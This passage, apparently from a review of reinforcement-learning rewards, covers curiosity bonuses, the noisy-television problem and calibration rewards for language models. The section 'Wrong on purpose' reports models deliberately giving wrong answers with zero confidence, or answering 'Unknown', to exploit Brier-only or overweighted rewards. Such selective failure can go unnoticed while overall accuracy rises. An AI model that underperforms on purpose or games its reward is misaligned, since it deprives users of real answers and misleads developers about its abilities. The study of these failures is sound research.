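The factor α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, κ = 4 and α = 0.5. The totals for a probable answer (B = 0.2) and an improbable one (B = 0.8) are:

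| | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.75 |

Unusual correct answers earn the highest reward, and confident mistakes receive the heaviest penalty. A wrong answer cannot earn more than a correct one, because the bonus never exceeds a quarter of the task reward. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, their bonus would be capped at 0, and confident and hesitant mistakes would earn the same reward.

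Dai and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The bonus raised the model's average score over four benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. Scores rose by about 2.5 points on each of two problem sets from AIME, a competition for school students, but by only 0.4 on the easier MATH benchmark. When the model had 16 tries at each question, the share of 2024 AIME questions it solved at least once rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

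These gains are modest, since 2.5 points is less than one question on a 30-question AIME set. The results also depended heavily on the weight's schedule. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2, the same as without the bonus. It rose to 48.7 with a linear decline, 49.7 with a cosine-shaped one, and 50.6 when the weight stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly. The headline figure comes from the best of these four schedules on the same benchmarks, so it is probably a little high.

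The bonus had a clearer effect on the model's confidence. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model assigned higher probability to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. Dai and colleagues call this "calibration collapse". With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

They also tried a second signal, the disagreement among several value estimates that share one network. This is closer to an ensemble's measure of epistemic uncertainty. With 16 estimates, it raised the average score of a PPO-trained model from 46.5 to 48.6. The disagreement fell during training and was larger on unfamiliar questions than on training ones, as a measure of uncertainty should be.

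### Surprise at the world or at oneself

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to calling such methods curious. They argue that a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions, chooses actions that should improve them further, and keeps what it has learned. CDE's perplexity bonus does not meet the first requirement, because it measures how improbable the model's own answer was, not how wrong the model was about anything outside itself.

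Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent that studies a new material. The agent could generate many varied hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order, or it could predict what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses. A bonus for unusual output encourages the first approach. They accept that varied output is useful, for example in escaping a poor solution, but they do not think it amounts to curiosity.

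The decomposition of surprisal supports their objection. A language model computes the probabilities of its own next tokens, so there is no unknown fact θ about them to learn. The information gain from seeing which token it samples is therefore zero, and the expected surprisal is the policy's entropy. Without the cap and the division by length, a plain policy-gradient update with this bonus would on average do the same as an ordinary entropy bonus. The model can also raise its reward by making its own output more random, which the robot at the coin-flip screen could not do. Burda and colleagues warned in their 2018 study of 54 environments that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. The cap and the declining weight limit this in CDE, which may be why the constant weight brought no gain.

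The best reply is that a mathematics problem has no outside world for the model to learn about. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Count Counts* that when a model adds a token to its text, the next state is just the old text plus that token, so the dynamics are fully known. The only unknown is the reward for the finished answer, so exploring means trying lines of reasoning whose reward is still uncertain. In CDE, the grader provides that reward, and an improbable answer earns a high total only if it is correct. The result then affects later answers through weight updates. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that these updates happen between training episodes, too late to guide what the model investigates within one.

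Zhang and colleagues' argument supports counting better than it supports perplexity. The uncertainty about an average reward falls roughly as 1/n after n visits, so they want a bonus that falls at the same rate. Exact texts almost never recur, and Dai and colleagues had found that a simple method of grouping similar answers put most of them in the same few groups. Zhang and colleagues instead train a network to predict random coin flips. Every time the model visits a state, they label it with a new list of values, each +1 or −1. The network cannot predict these values, so it minimizes its error by outputting their average across visits, whose expected square after n visits is exactly 1/n. A state visited four times gives about 0.25, and one visited 100 times about 0.01. Similar texts share their counts because the network produces similar outputs for them.

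After filtering these values to remove weak and isolated signals, Zhang and colleagues add them up along an answer and take the square root of the total. They report better results than strong baselines on mathematics and writing database queries. Unlike perplexity, a count-based bonus falls as the model gains experience, even if its choice between two phrasings stays random. The bonus can still reward an odd wording that has no effect on the grade, so novelty is only a rough substitute for uncertainty about the reward.

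The reply does not extend to agents that use tools. When a language model runs a program or queries a website, the response comes from outside, and the model may have no idea what it will be. A perplexity bonus favours an unusual command whose result the agent can predict exactly over a routine one whose result would overturn its beliefs. Amayuelas and colleagues point to WorldLLM, a system that keeps hypotheses in plain language about how its environment responds and chooses actions for what they may reveal. Of the rewards tested there, prediction error worked best, but it is safe only if the environment has no noisy television.

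## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

An agent rewarded for surprise keeps seeking out random noise because the noise never becomes predictable. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding only reducible error, the part of the prediction error that more experience would remove. They have three main ways of doing so.

Information gain rewards the agent for how far an observation s shifts its beliefs about the unknown facts θ, given the history h:

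KL(p(θ | h, s) ‖ p(θ | h))

Learning progress rewards an improvement in the model's predictions. The classic form compares the probability that the model gives to s after learning from it with the probability it gave before:

log p_after(s) − log p_before(s)

Noise subtraction starts from the prediction error and deducts the error that randomness alone would cause. If surprisal measures the error, the reward is

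−log p_before(s) − H(s | h, θ)

With an ideal model, all three rewards solve the problem of the delivery robot's screen, which shows a new fair coin flip at every look. The robot earns nothing for looking, because a flip changes no beliefs, improves no predictions and carries exactly the expected 1 bit of noise. The door is either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with even odds, so the robot earns 1 bit the first time it tries the door and nothing afterwards.

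The three rewards differ when the robot also has to learn how random something is. Suppose the robot starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, and the coin is fair. The table gives the rewards in bits.

| Reward | Coin known to be fair | Door, first try | Coin of unknown bias, first flip | The same coin after 49 heads and 49 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
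| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.014 |
| Noise subtraction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learning progress exceeds information gain because it tests the model on the same flip the model just learned from. Noise subtraction gives no reward because the robot's first guess of 50% was already right, and the robot only had to become sure of it. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, noise subtraction would give an average reward of 0.53 bits for the first flip.

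None of these rewards is easy to compute for a neural network. Information gain requires explicit beliefs about every possible environment, learning progress requires retraining the model as observations arrive, and noise subtraction requires an estimate of the noise.

### Predicting the noise

The aleatoric mapping agents in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* learn to predict the noise. Their network has two outputs, the expected next observation μ̂ and a variance σ̂² for each of its components. The reward is

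‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η Σᵢ σ̂ᵢ²

where s′ is the actual next observation and η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The network trains to minimise

Σᵢ [(s′ᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² / σ̂ᵢ² + λ log σ̂ᵢ²]

The model can reduce the first term on noisy transitions by predicting a large variance, and the second term stops it from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the mean squared error on a noisy transition is v, the best variance to predict is v/λ. For the coin flip, v is 0.25, so with λ and η both set to 1, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

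In the paper's grid world, the action that scrambles half the next observation hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agents. Agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement also resisted it, while random network distillation did poorly. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the agents received only intrinsic reward, and the noisy action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The aleatoric mapping agents did significantly better there than every alternative, including the ensemble. The paper suggests that ensembles fail when the noisy action can produce very many new images. Without the noisy action, random network distillation and the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues did better than the aleatoric mapping agents.

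The Atari game Bank Heist contains randomness that can distract an agent in the same way as a noisy television. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze. An agent with inverse-model features kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Subtracting the predicted noise from the same agent's reward ended this behaviour.

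The method's performance depends on its settings. In the grid world with λ at 0.1, agents visited 100 new states without the noisy action and 92 with it. With λ at 1, they visited 85 without it and 5 with it. In Mario, the setting that worked best without noise took the agent 1,092 units, but only 451 when noise was present. A developer who does not know whether an environment contains this kind of noise would have trouble choosing a setting.

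The variance estimate can also be wrong in the places an agent should explore, because, as the paper acknowledges, such estimates may be unreliable far from the training data. Suppose the delivery robot has tried many doors once each and found half of them locked. For the next door, the network may predict a value halfway between locked and unlocked with a variance of 0.25, as it would for a coin flip. The robot then gets no reward for trying the handle, although one try would show whether the door is locked.

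### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Learning progress requires no estimate of the noise, but its classic form can still reward noise when the model is a neural network. Suppose a network predicts 0.5 for the coin flip and the coin lands heads, which counts as 1. One training step moves the prediction to 0.51, so the error on that flip falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and the robot receives a reward of 0.01. The next tails moves the prediction back, and the robot receives about the same reward again. The robot keeps receiving rewards this way even though the network learns nothing over time.

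Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by measuring progress on observations that the model has not yet trained on. Their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. Its error ε is the logarithm of the mean squared difference from the actual one.
2. The agent stores recent errors along with the observations and actions that led to them.
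3. At each update of the dynamics model, a second network g trains on the stored errors, so that it predicts how large an error the previous version would have made.
4. The agent receives the predicted old error minus the actual new one:

r = g(o, a) − ε

On the coin-flip screen, the old and new versions of the model make the same error on average, so the average reward is zero. At the door, noise subtraction would reward the robot's first visit, but here the robot earns its reward mainly on a return visit, after an update has made the new version's error smaller than the old version's.

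Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. The bound is weaker than that name suggests because, although a large information gain guarantees a large reward, the reward can also be large when the gain is small. The proof also averages the old error over many possible models, whereas the algorithm averages the errors of a single old model over recent observations. For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence for the reward than the theorem is.

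In one experiment, a picture of the digit 0 always led to the same picture, and a picture of 1 led to a picture of a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both kinds of transition fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric mapping's reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it was higher for the random transitions.

The agents then explored a 3D maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. LPM agents visited an average of 1,434 positions over ten runs when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. In both conditions, they visited more positions than agents using any other method. Without noise, LPM agents visited about 1,269 positions, slightly fewer than the 1,276 for EDT, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode. LPM agents visited more positions with the flickering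 wall than without it, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large.

Another test used a continuous version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The noisy version let the agent freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table gives the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited.

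| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error, inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but three of these alternatives explored more when there was no noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because LPM's coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across five runs.

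LPM had the highest score in four of six Atari tests, which used three games, each with and without a noisy action. In Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. LPM's reward had been fading but rose sharply when the agent reached an unexplored area. A reward for learning can therefore guide an agent through a game even when points are rare.

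### Estimating the lowest attainable error

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) again use subtraction, but they subtract the lowest error the model could reach instead of a predicted variance. They start from a more ambitious reward, which would give the agent, after every update, the total drop in the model's error over all the transitions it has visited. An update that made predictions worse for earlier transitions would therefore reduce the reward.

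Computing this directly would mean retesting the model on its whole history at every step. Without discounting, however, the sum simplifies. Suppose the error on one transition is 8 at the time of the visit and falls to 5, then 3, then 1 by the end of training. The drops are 3, 2 and 2, and they add up to 8 − 1. The total reward over a whole run is therefore the sum, over all visits, of

error at the visit − error at the end of training

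The final error is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. It learns to predict the error that remains on a transition just after the world model has learned from it. This error stays high for the coin and falls towards zero for the door. Setting the final error to zero gives Schmidhuber's original reward for prediction error, and replacing it with the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress.

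The critic's estimate also includes any error that remains because the model is too small. An agent would therefore lose interest in a pattern that is predictable in principle but that its model cannot learn. Aleatoric mapping is not designed to have this effect.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the reward on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts at the boundary, on the random side. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the world model's average error on the left half. The last column of the table gives the share of the final 5,000 steps that the agent spent in the left half.

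| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus a separate running average for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, position as input | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
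| Random network distillation, pixels as input | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The critic did better than every method that had no privileged knowledge of the noise. Rewarding one-step learning progress worked much better than rewarding prediction error but worse than moving randomly, as one would expect if the network keeps adjusting to noise. Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles and the learnable half is next to the start.

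Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the ranking, so which cells an agent visits, and in what order, must matter too. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it spent among the random cells, but the randomly moving agent spent more time there and finished with less than half the visit-count agent's error.

The test was also easy for a critic. Once the world model predicts 0.5 for every random pixel, its error on a random cell is √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07, at every visit. The critic therefore has to learn only one constant for half the grid, and it came within 5% of that value by step 400. Noise whose strength varied from moment to moment would be harder to subtract.

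A similar correction has helped simulated robot arms. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained a vision network on images that a robot collected by moving in front of a camera. The basic reward was the network's error in reconstructing each image. Adding a world model's raw prediction error to the reward lowered the final reconstruction error by 6.8%. Replacing the raw error with its logarithm relative to the error expected for that state and action lowered it by 14.5%. The raw error encouraged large, jerky movements, which are always hard to predict, while the corrected reward produced smoother ones. The scenes contained no deliberate source of noise, such as a noisy television, so subtracting an expected error can be useful even without one.

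### Models that learn without retraining

Both LPM and Curiosity-Critic retrain a network as the agent explores. A sequence model such as a transformer can instead learn in context. After training on many environments, its predictions improve as the history in its input grows, without any change to its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues ask whether such a model's predictions are enough to compute information gain.

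Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from finitely many of the model's predicted probabilities equals information gain on average in every environment, even if the model is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Suppose a corridor lamp switches on or off at each step with a fixed probability. In one group of buildings, this probability is always 25%. In another, it is 5% in half the buildings and 45% in the other half. The model gives the first switch a probability of 25% in both groups, so a reward based on that prediction alone has the same average in both. But the first observation provides no information about the lamp's switching probability in the first group and 0.17 bits on average in the second. A reward that uses more predictions can have different averages in these two groups, but for any finite number of predictions, there is another pair of groups with the same average reward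 and different information gain.

Their best candidate measures how much an observation sₜ helps the model predict the rest of the episode:

log ρ(future | history with sₜ) − log ρ(future | history without sₜ)

where ρ is the probability that the model assigns. On average this equals the information gain plus one term and minus another. The term it subtracts is whatever sₜ reveals about the environment that later observations do not, and it disappears as episodes get longer. The added term does not disappear. It measures how much sₜ helps to predict the next state simply because one state leads to the next.

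This bias could create a new kind of noisy-television problem. Suppose the delivery robot already knows that a faulty lift takes it to one of eight floors at random. The robot learns nothing new about the building by seeing which floor it has reached, but it can better predict its next view. The formula would therefore give it 3 bits of reward for each ride. Elmoznino and colleagues show that leaving a gap between sₜ and the predicted future removes the bias only as both the gap and the episode become infinitely long, which is impractical.

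The problem eases when an action's result does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. The added term is then always zero, and the model can also compute classic learning progress by predicting what would happen if the agent repeated its last action. Information gain lies between the two rewards. For the first of two flips of the coin of unknown bias, the new reward is 0.08 bits, information gain is 0.28 bits and learning progress is 0.42 bits. If more flips follow, the new reward for the first flip approaches 0.28 bits. Learning progress approaches information gain only as both fall to zero, and in the earlier table it was still about twice information gain after 98 flips.

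Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three such settings. In the function-measuring task with checkerboard noise, where surprisal had done worse than random choice, both rewards produced data as useful as the data from an agent trained directly on the quality of its final estimate. Of 1,000 random paths, those with the highest new reward avoided the noisy squares, while those with the highest surprisal clustered on them.

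In Mastermind, both rewards stayed effective after the researchers added the colour that scrambles a guess. In the third setting, Alchemy, the agent has to work out how potions transform stones. Surprisal and the new reward did well in the ordinary version, followed by learning progress. When one type of stone gave random results, the surprisal agent again did worse than random choice, and the new reward performed best.

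All three settings belong to the easier class, so the experiments do not show how much the remaining bias would harm an agent that moves through a building. The sequence models were trained on randomly chosen actions, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that the models' predictions may get worse on the more informative data that a skilled explorer collects.

### Searching for tests that change beliefs

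A language model can state its beliefs, which offers a cruder way to measure information gain. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used it to search datasets for scientific findings. The reward guides a search and does not train the language model. For each hypothesis, the system does the following:

1. It asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the positive answers.
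2. It writes and runs a program that tests the hypothesis on the data.
3. It shows the model the result and asks again the same number of times.
4. It turns the counts into a probability distribution before and after the test. The KL divergence between the two measures the change in belief.

The search receives a reward of 1 if the average belief crosses 50%, and 0 otherwise. The system pools both sets of answers to compute the new average. With ten answers in each set, going from two positive answers to nine would count as a surprise because the average rises to 55%, but going from two to seven would not because it only reaches 45%. A tree search then looks for more hypotheses near those that led to surprises, while still trying other branches.

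In 500 tests on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same reward. It matters more whether people are surprised too. Agarwal and colleagues ran the same search with four rewards and had people with advanced science degrees rate 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

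| Reward for the search | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says the hypothesis is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. However, raters judged the hypotheses found by the first method to be no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how subjective those two qualities are. It may also be that surprising facts about a dataset are often not very useful.

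The original system overcounted surprises. It always measured the model's initial belief without giving it earlier findings, so a hypothesis that followed from a previous result could count as a surprise again. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it kept no record of the doors it had tried and earned 1 bit each time it returned to one.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its first opinion. This reduced the average number of surprises in a run of 200 tests by about 37%, from 85 to 53. Human experts found the same flaw on a smaller scale, judging that earlier findings were already relevant to 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

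Correcting the reward alone barely changed the number of real surprises the search found. The search improved when the method for choosing the next hypothesis changed. The new version discards near-duplicates and any hypothesis for which earlier findings have already substantially changed the model's assessment, then picks the candidate least like those already tested. It found 31% more surprises by the corrected measure, or about 41 more in 500 tests. With these rules, the old reward did about as well as the new one.

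## Rewarding correct predictions and rewarding confident mistakes

AutoDiscovery rewarded its search when a test overturned a language model's belief, so its best finds were cases where the model had been wrong. Researchers have also built rewards directly from whether a prediction was right and how confident it was. A calibration reward is highest when a highly confident prediction is correct, and a confident-error reward is highest when such a prediction is wrong. The table gives an example of each.

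| Prediction | Calibration reward | Confident-error reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Right, 50% confident | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, 50% confident | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −0.81 | 0.66 |

The calibration reward trains the model that makes the predictions. The confident-error reward trains a policy that chooses what the agent will experience, while a separate predictor learns to predict accurately.

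### Accuracy plus honest confidence

Developers who train language models to reason usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance, so the model learns to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) as a remedy. The model states an answer and its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1, and receives

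z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals p, which gives an average of p². A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. If it finds an answer with an 80% chance of being right and states 80% confidence, its average rises to 0.64, so the reward still favors more accurate answers. A model trained this way should become calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

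However, RLCR rewards a model less for improving on the questions it most often gets wrong. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the average reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. The ordinary reward would add 0.10 in both cases.

### Wrong on purpose

If developers drop the reward for correctness and keep only the Brier score, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 when p is 70%. The model can do better on any question by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0, the highest possible score. A correct answer stated with full confidence also earns 0, but the model can't be certain of being right on every question.

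Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to do this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs at random, so some questions lost the facts they depended on. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

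| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.04% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

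When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset and difficulty level. Training with RLCR's reward kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

Doubling the weight of the Brier score led to a partial collapse. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct then earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gains by failing on purpose at those questions. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Models that exploited such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this selective failure, since a model's overall accuracy may still rise during training. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. A model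 may therefore not find the loophole, and Tan and colleagues do not yet know what determines whether it does.

The log score is minus the surprisal of the outcome under the stated confidence q, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It also gives a model the best expected score for reporting its true confidence, but it has no lower limit. A mistake made with 99.9% confidence loses 6.9, far more than the 1 that a correct answer earns. With this score, an honest model loses on average whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to fail on purpose if the scoring rule is bounded, and that no finite reward does so for the log score. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, shrinking the log score to less than a fifth of its size was enough to keep accuracy normal, because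 failing on purpose then earns more only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%. With the Brier score as RLCR uses it, failing on purpose never earns more, but it would at low chances of success if the score's weight were above 1.

Tan and colleagues also explain honest confidence with a quiz. A right answer scores 1, a skipped question 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Suppose a model faces many such quizzes with different values of t, and answers whenever t is below its stated confidence q. If it overstates its confidence, it answers when it should skip, and if it understates its confidence, it skips when it should answer. RLCR's reward is the model's total score across these quizzes, with each quiz weighted by 2(1 − t). Developers who worry more about overconfidence can give more weight to quizzes with high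 penalties. In the experiments, rewards weighted this way tended to produce less overconfident models.

### Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, a third of them without any of the relevant paragraphs. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was. The researchers tested the model on six other datasets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives this error in percentage points.

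| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Ordinary training made calibration on unfamiliar tasks worse, while RLCR halved the error to 21 points, which is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a user who relied on the model's confidence on a new task would often be badly misled. They also sampled several different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidences in these answers often added up to more than 100%.

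On unfamiliar subjects, the RLCR model's confidence percentages were inaccurate, but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC, here the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks. Ordinary training left it at 0.50, no better than chance.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points on HotpotQA and from 21 to 26 on other datasets. Asking the conventionally trained model to write such an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points on HotpotQA and from 46 to 39 on the other datasets.

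Better calibration did not reliably make the model more accurate on new tasks. RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate than ordinary training in the experiment above, but 1.6 points less accurate when both methods trained on mathematics and were tested on other subjects. Another version, which first imitated 500 examples of a stronger model carefully expressing doubt, had the lowest calibration error outside mathematics, at 18 points, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Stated confidence can still improve answers. When the researchers drew several answers to each question and took a vote, weighting each vote by its confidence gave better results than counting votes equally.

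### A calibration reward that failed on new problems

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) found that a Brier reward did not improve calibration on unfamiliar problems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model questions and answers generated in advance, and trained it only to state how likely each answer was to be wrong. Because the answers were fixed, the model could not increase its reward by producing wrong answers, so a pure Brier reward was safe.

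They compared this reward with one based on how much the model's answers vary. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how widely their meanings were spread, using a form of entropy. They then fitted a curve to labelled examples to turn this spread into a probability of error, u*. The model received

1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|)

for stating a probability u. Training used general-knowledge questions, and the unfamiliar test was GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems.

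| Method | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| No training, but told to reason first | 34.2% | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 3.15% | 0.67 |

On GSM8K, the Brier-trained model was no better calibrated than the untrained model and worse calibrated than a model that was only told to reason. The model trained with the entropy-based reward was better calibrated than the Brier-trained one, but only because its overall level of confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. The two trained models were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The entropy-based reward therefore helps a user who needs a percentage, but it doesn't make wrong answers easier to identify.

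One likely reason for the entropy-based method's advantage is that its targets are less noisy. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a model needs many examples to learn that a certain kind of question deserves 70% confidence, whereas the entropy-based target gives a figure like 70% directly. But the comparison used only one model and one unfamiliar dataset, and a confidence level learned from trivia might happen to suit GSM8K. With a Brier term in its reward, Damani and colleagues' model, which learned to answer and to judge its answers together, did improve on unfamiliar tasks.

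Entropy-based targets also miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in every sample, so the spread is small and the target indicates that the answer is probably right. The Brier reward penalises this kind of mistake, as long as the training questions include it.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extend RLCR by asking the model for two numbers, its confidence q in the answer and its confidence c in the reasoning that led there. They subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

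- if the answer is right: λ₁(q − c)²
- if the answer is wrong: λ₂c²

The aim is to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on doubtful reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, calibration error on six unfamiliar datasets was 50 points with ordinary training, 20 with RLCR and 16 with RL-ARC. Accuracy on those datasets was 47.6%, 46.0% and 47.3% respectively, so RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy lost with RLCR. Calibration improved in the same order for two other models. For those models, RLCR gave higher accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than ordinary training, and RL-ARC added another 0.6 and 1.2 points.

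With the extra penalty, RLCR no longer guarantees that a model earns the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. If both weights are 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. Understating confidence may help a model that would otherwise be overconfident on new tasks, but the penalty only lowers stated confidence, so it would hurt a model that was already too cautious.

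The formula does not fully explain the results, either. Lee and Lee found the lowest calibration error, 15 points, when they kept only the penalty for wrong answers. That penalty does not contain q, so it does not directly train the model to lower its confidence in the answer. Perhaps a model that learns to state low confidence in its reasoning also tends to state low confidence in its answer. RL-ARC also did not help this model recognise its mistakes. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.54, the same as RLCR's and barely above chance.

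### Rewarding errors made with high confidence

All these methods train a model on questions that somebody else has chosen. An agent that moves around also chooses what it will have to predict, and a reward for correct predictions would then favour dull, predictable places. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, gave the policy that chooses an agent's actions nearly the opposite incentive. A separate predictor guesses what will happen next with confidence q, and the policy receives

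- 1 − q if the prediction is right
- qⁿ if the prediction is wrong

They compare this to a scientist who sets up an experiment with a firmly expected outcome and tries to contradict it. The power n makes the reward for an error rise steeply as confidence approaches 1.

If the predictor is right with probability p, the average reward is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)qⁿ

For a calibrated predictor, q equals p, and the average becomes

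(1 − p)(p + pⁿ)

The second factor never exceeds 2, while the first shrinks to 0 as p approaches 1. Confident mistakes earn the largest rewards, but a calibrated predictor rarely makes them. The table shows some averages for n = 4, chosen for illustration.

| Predictor | Confidence | Actually right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.002 |
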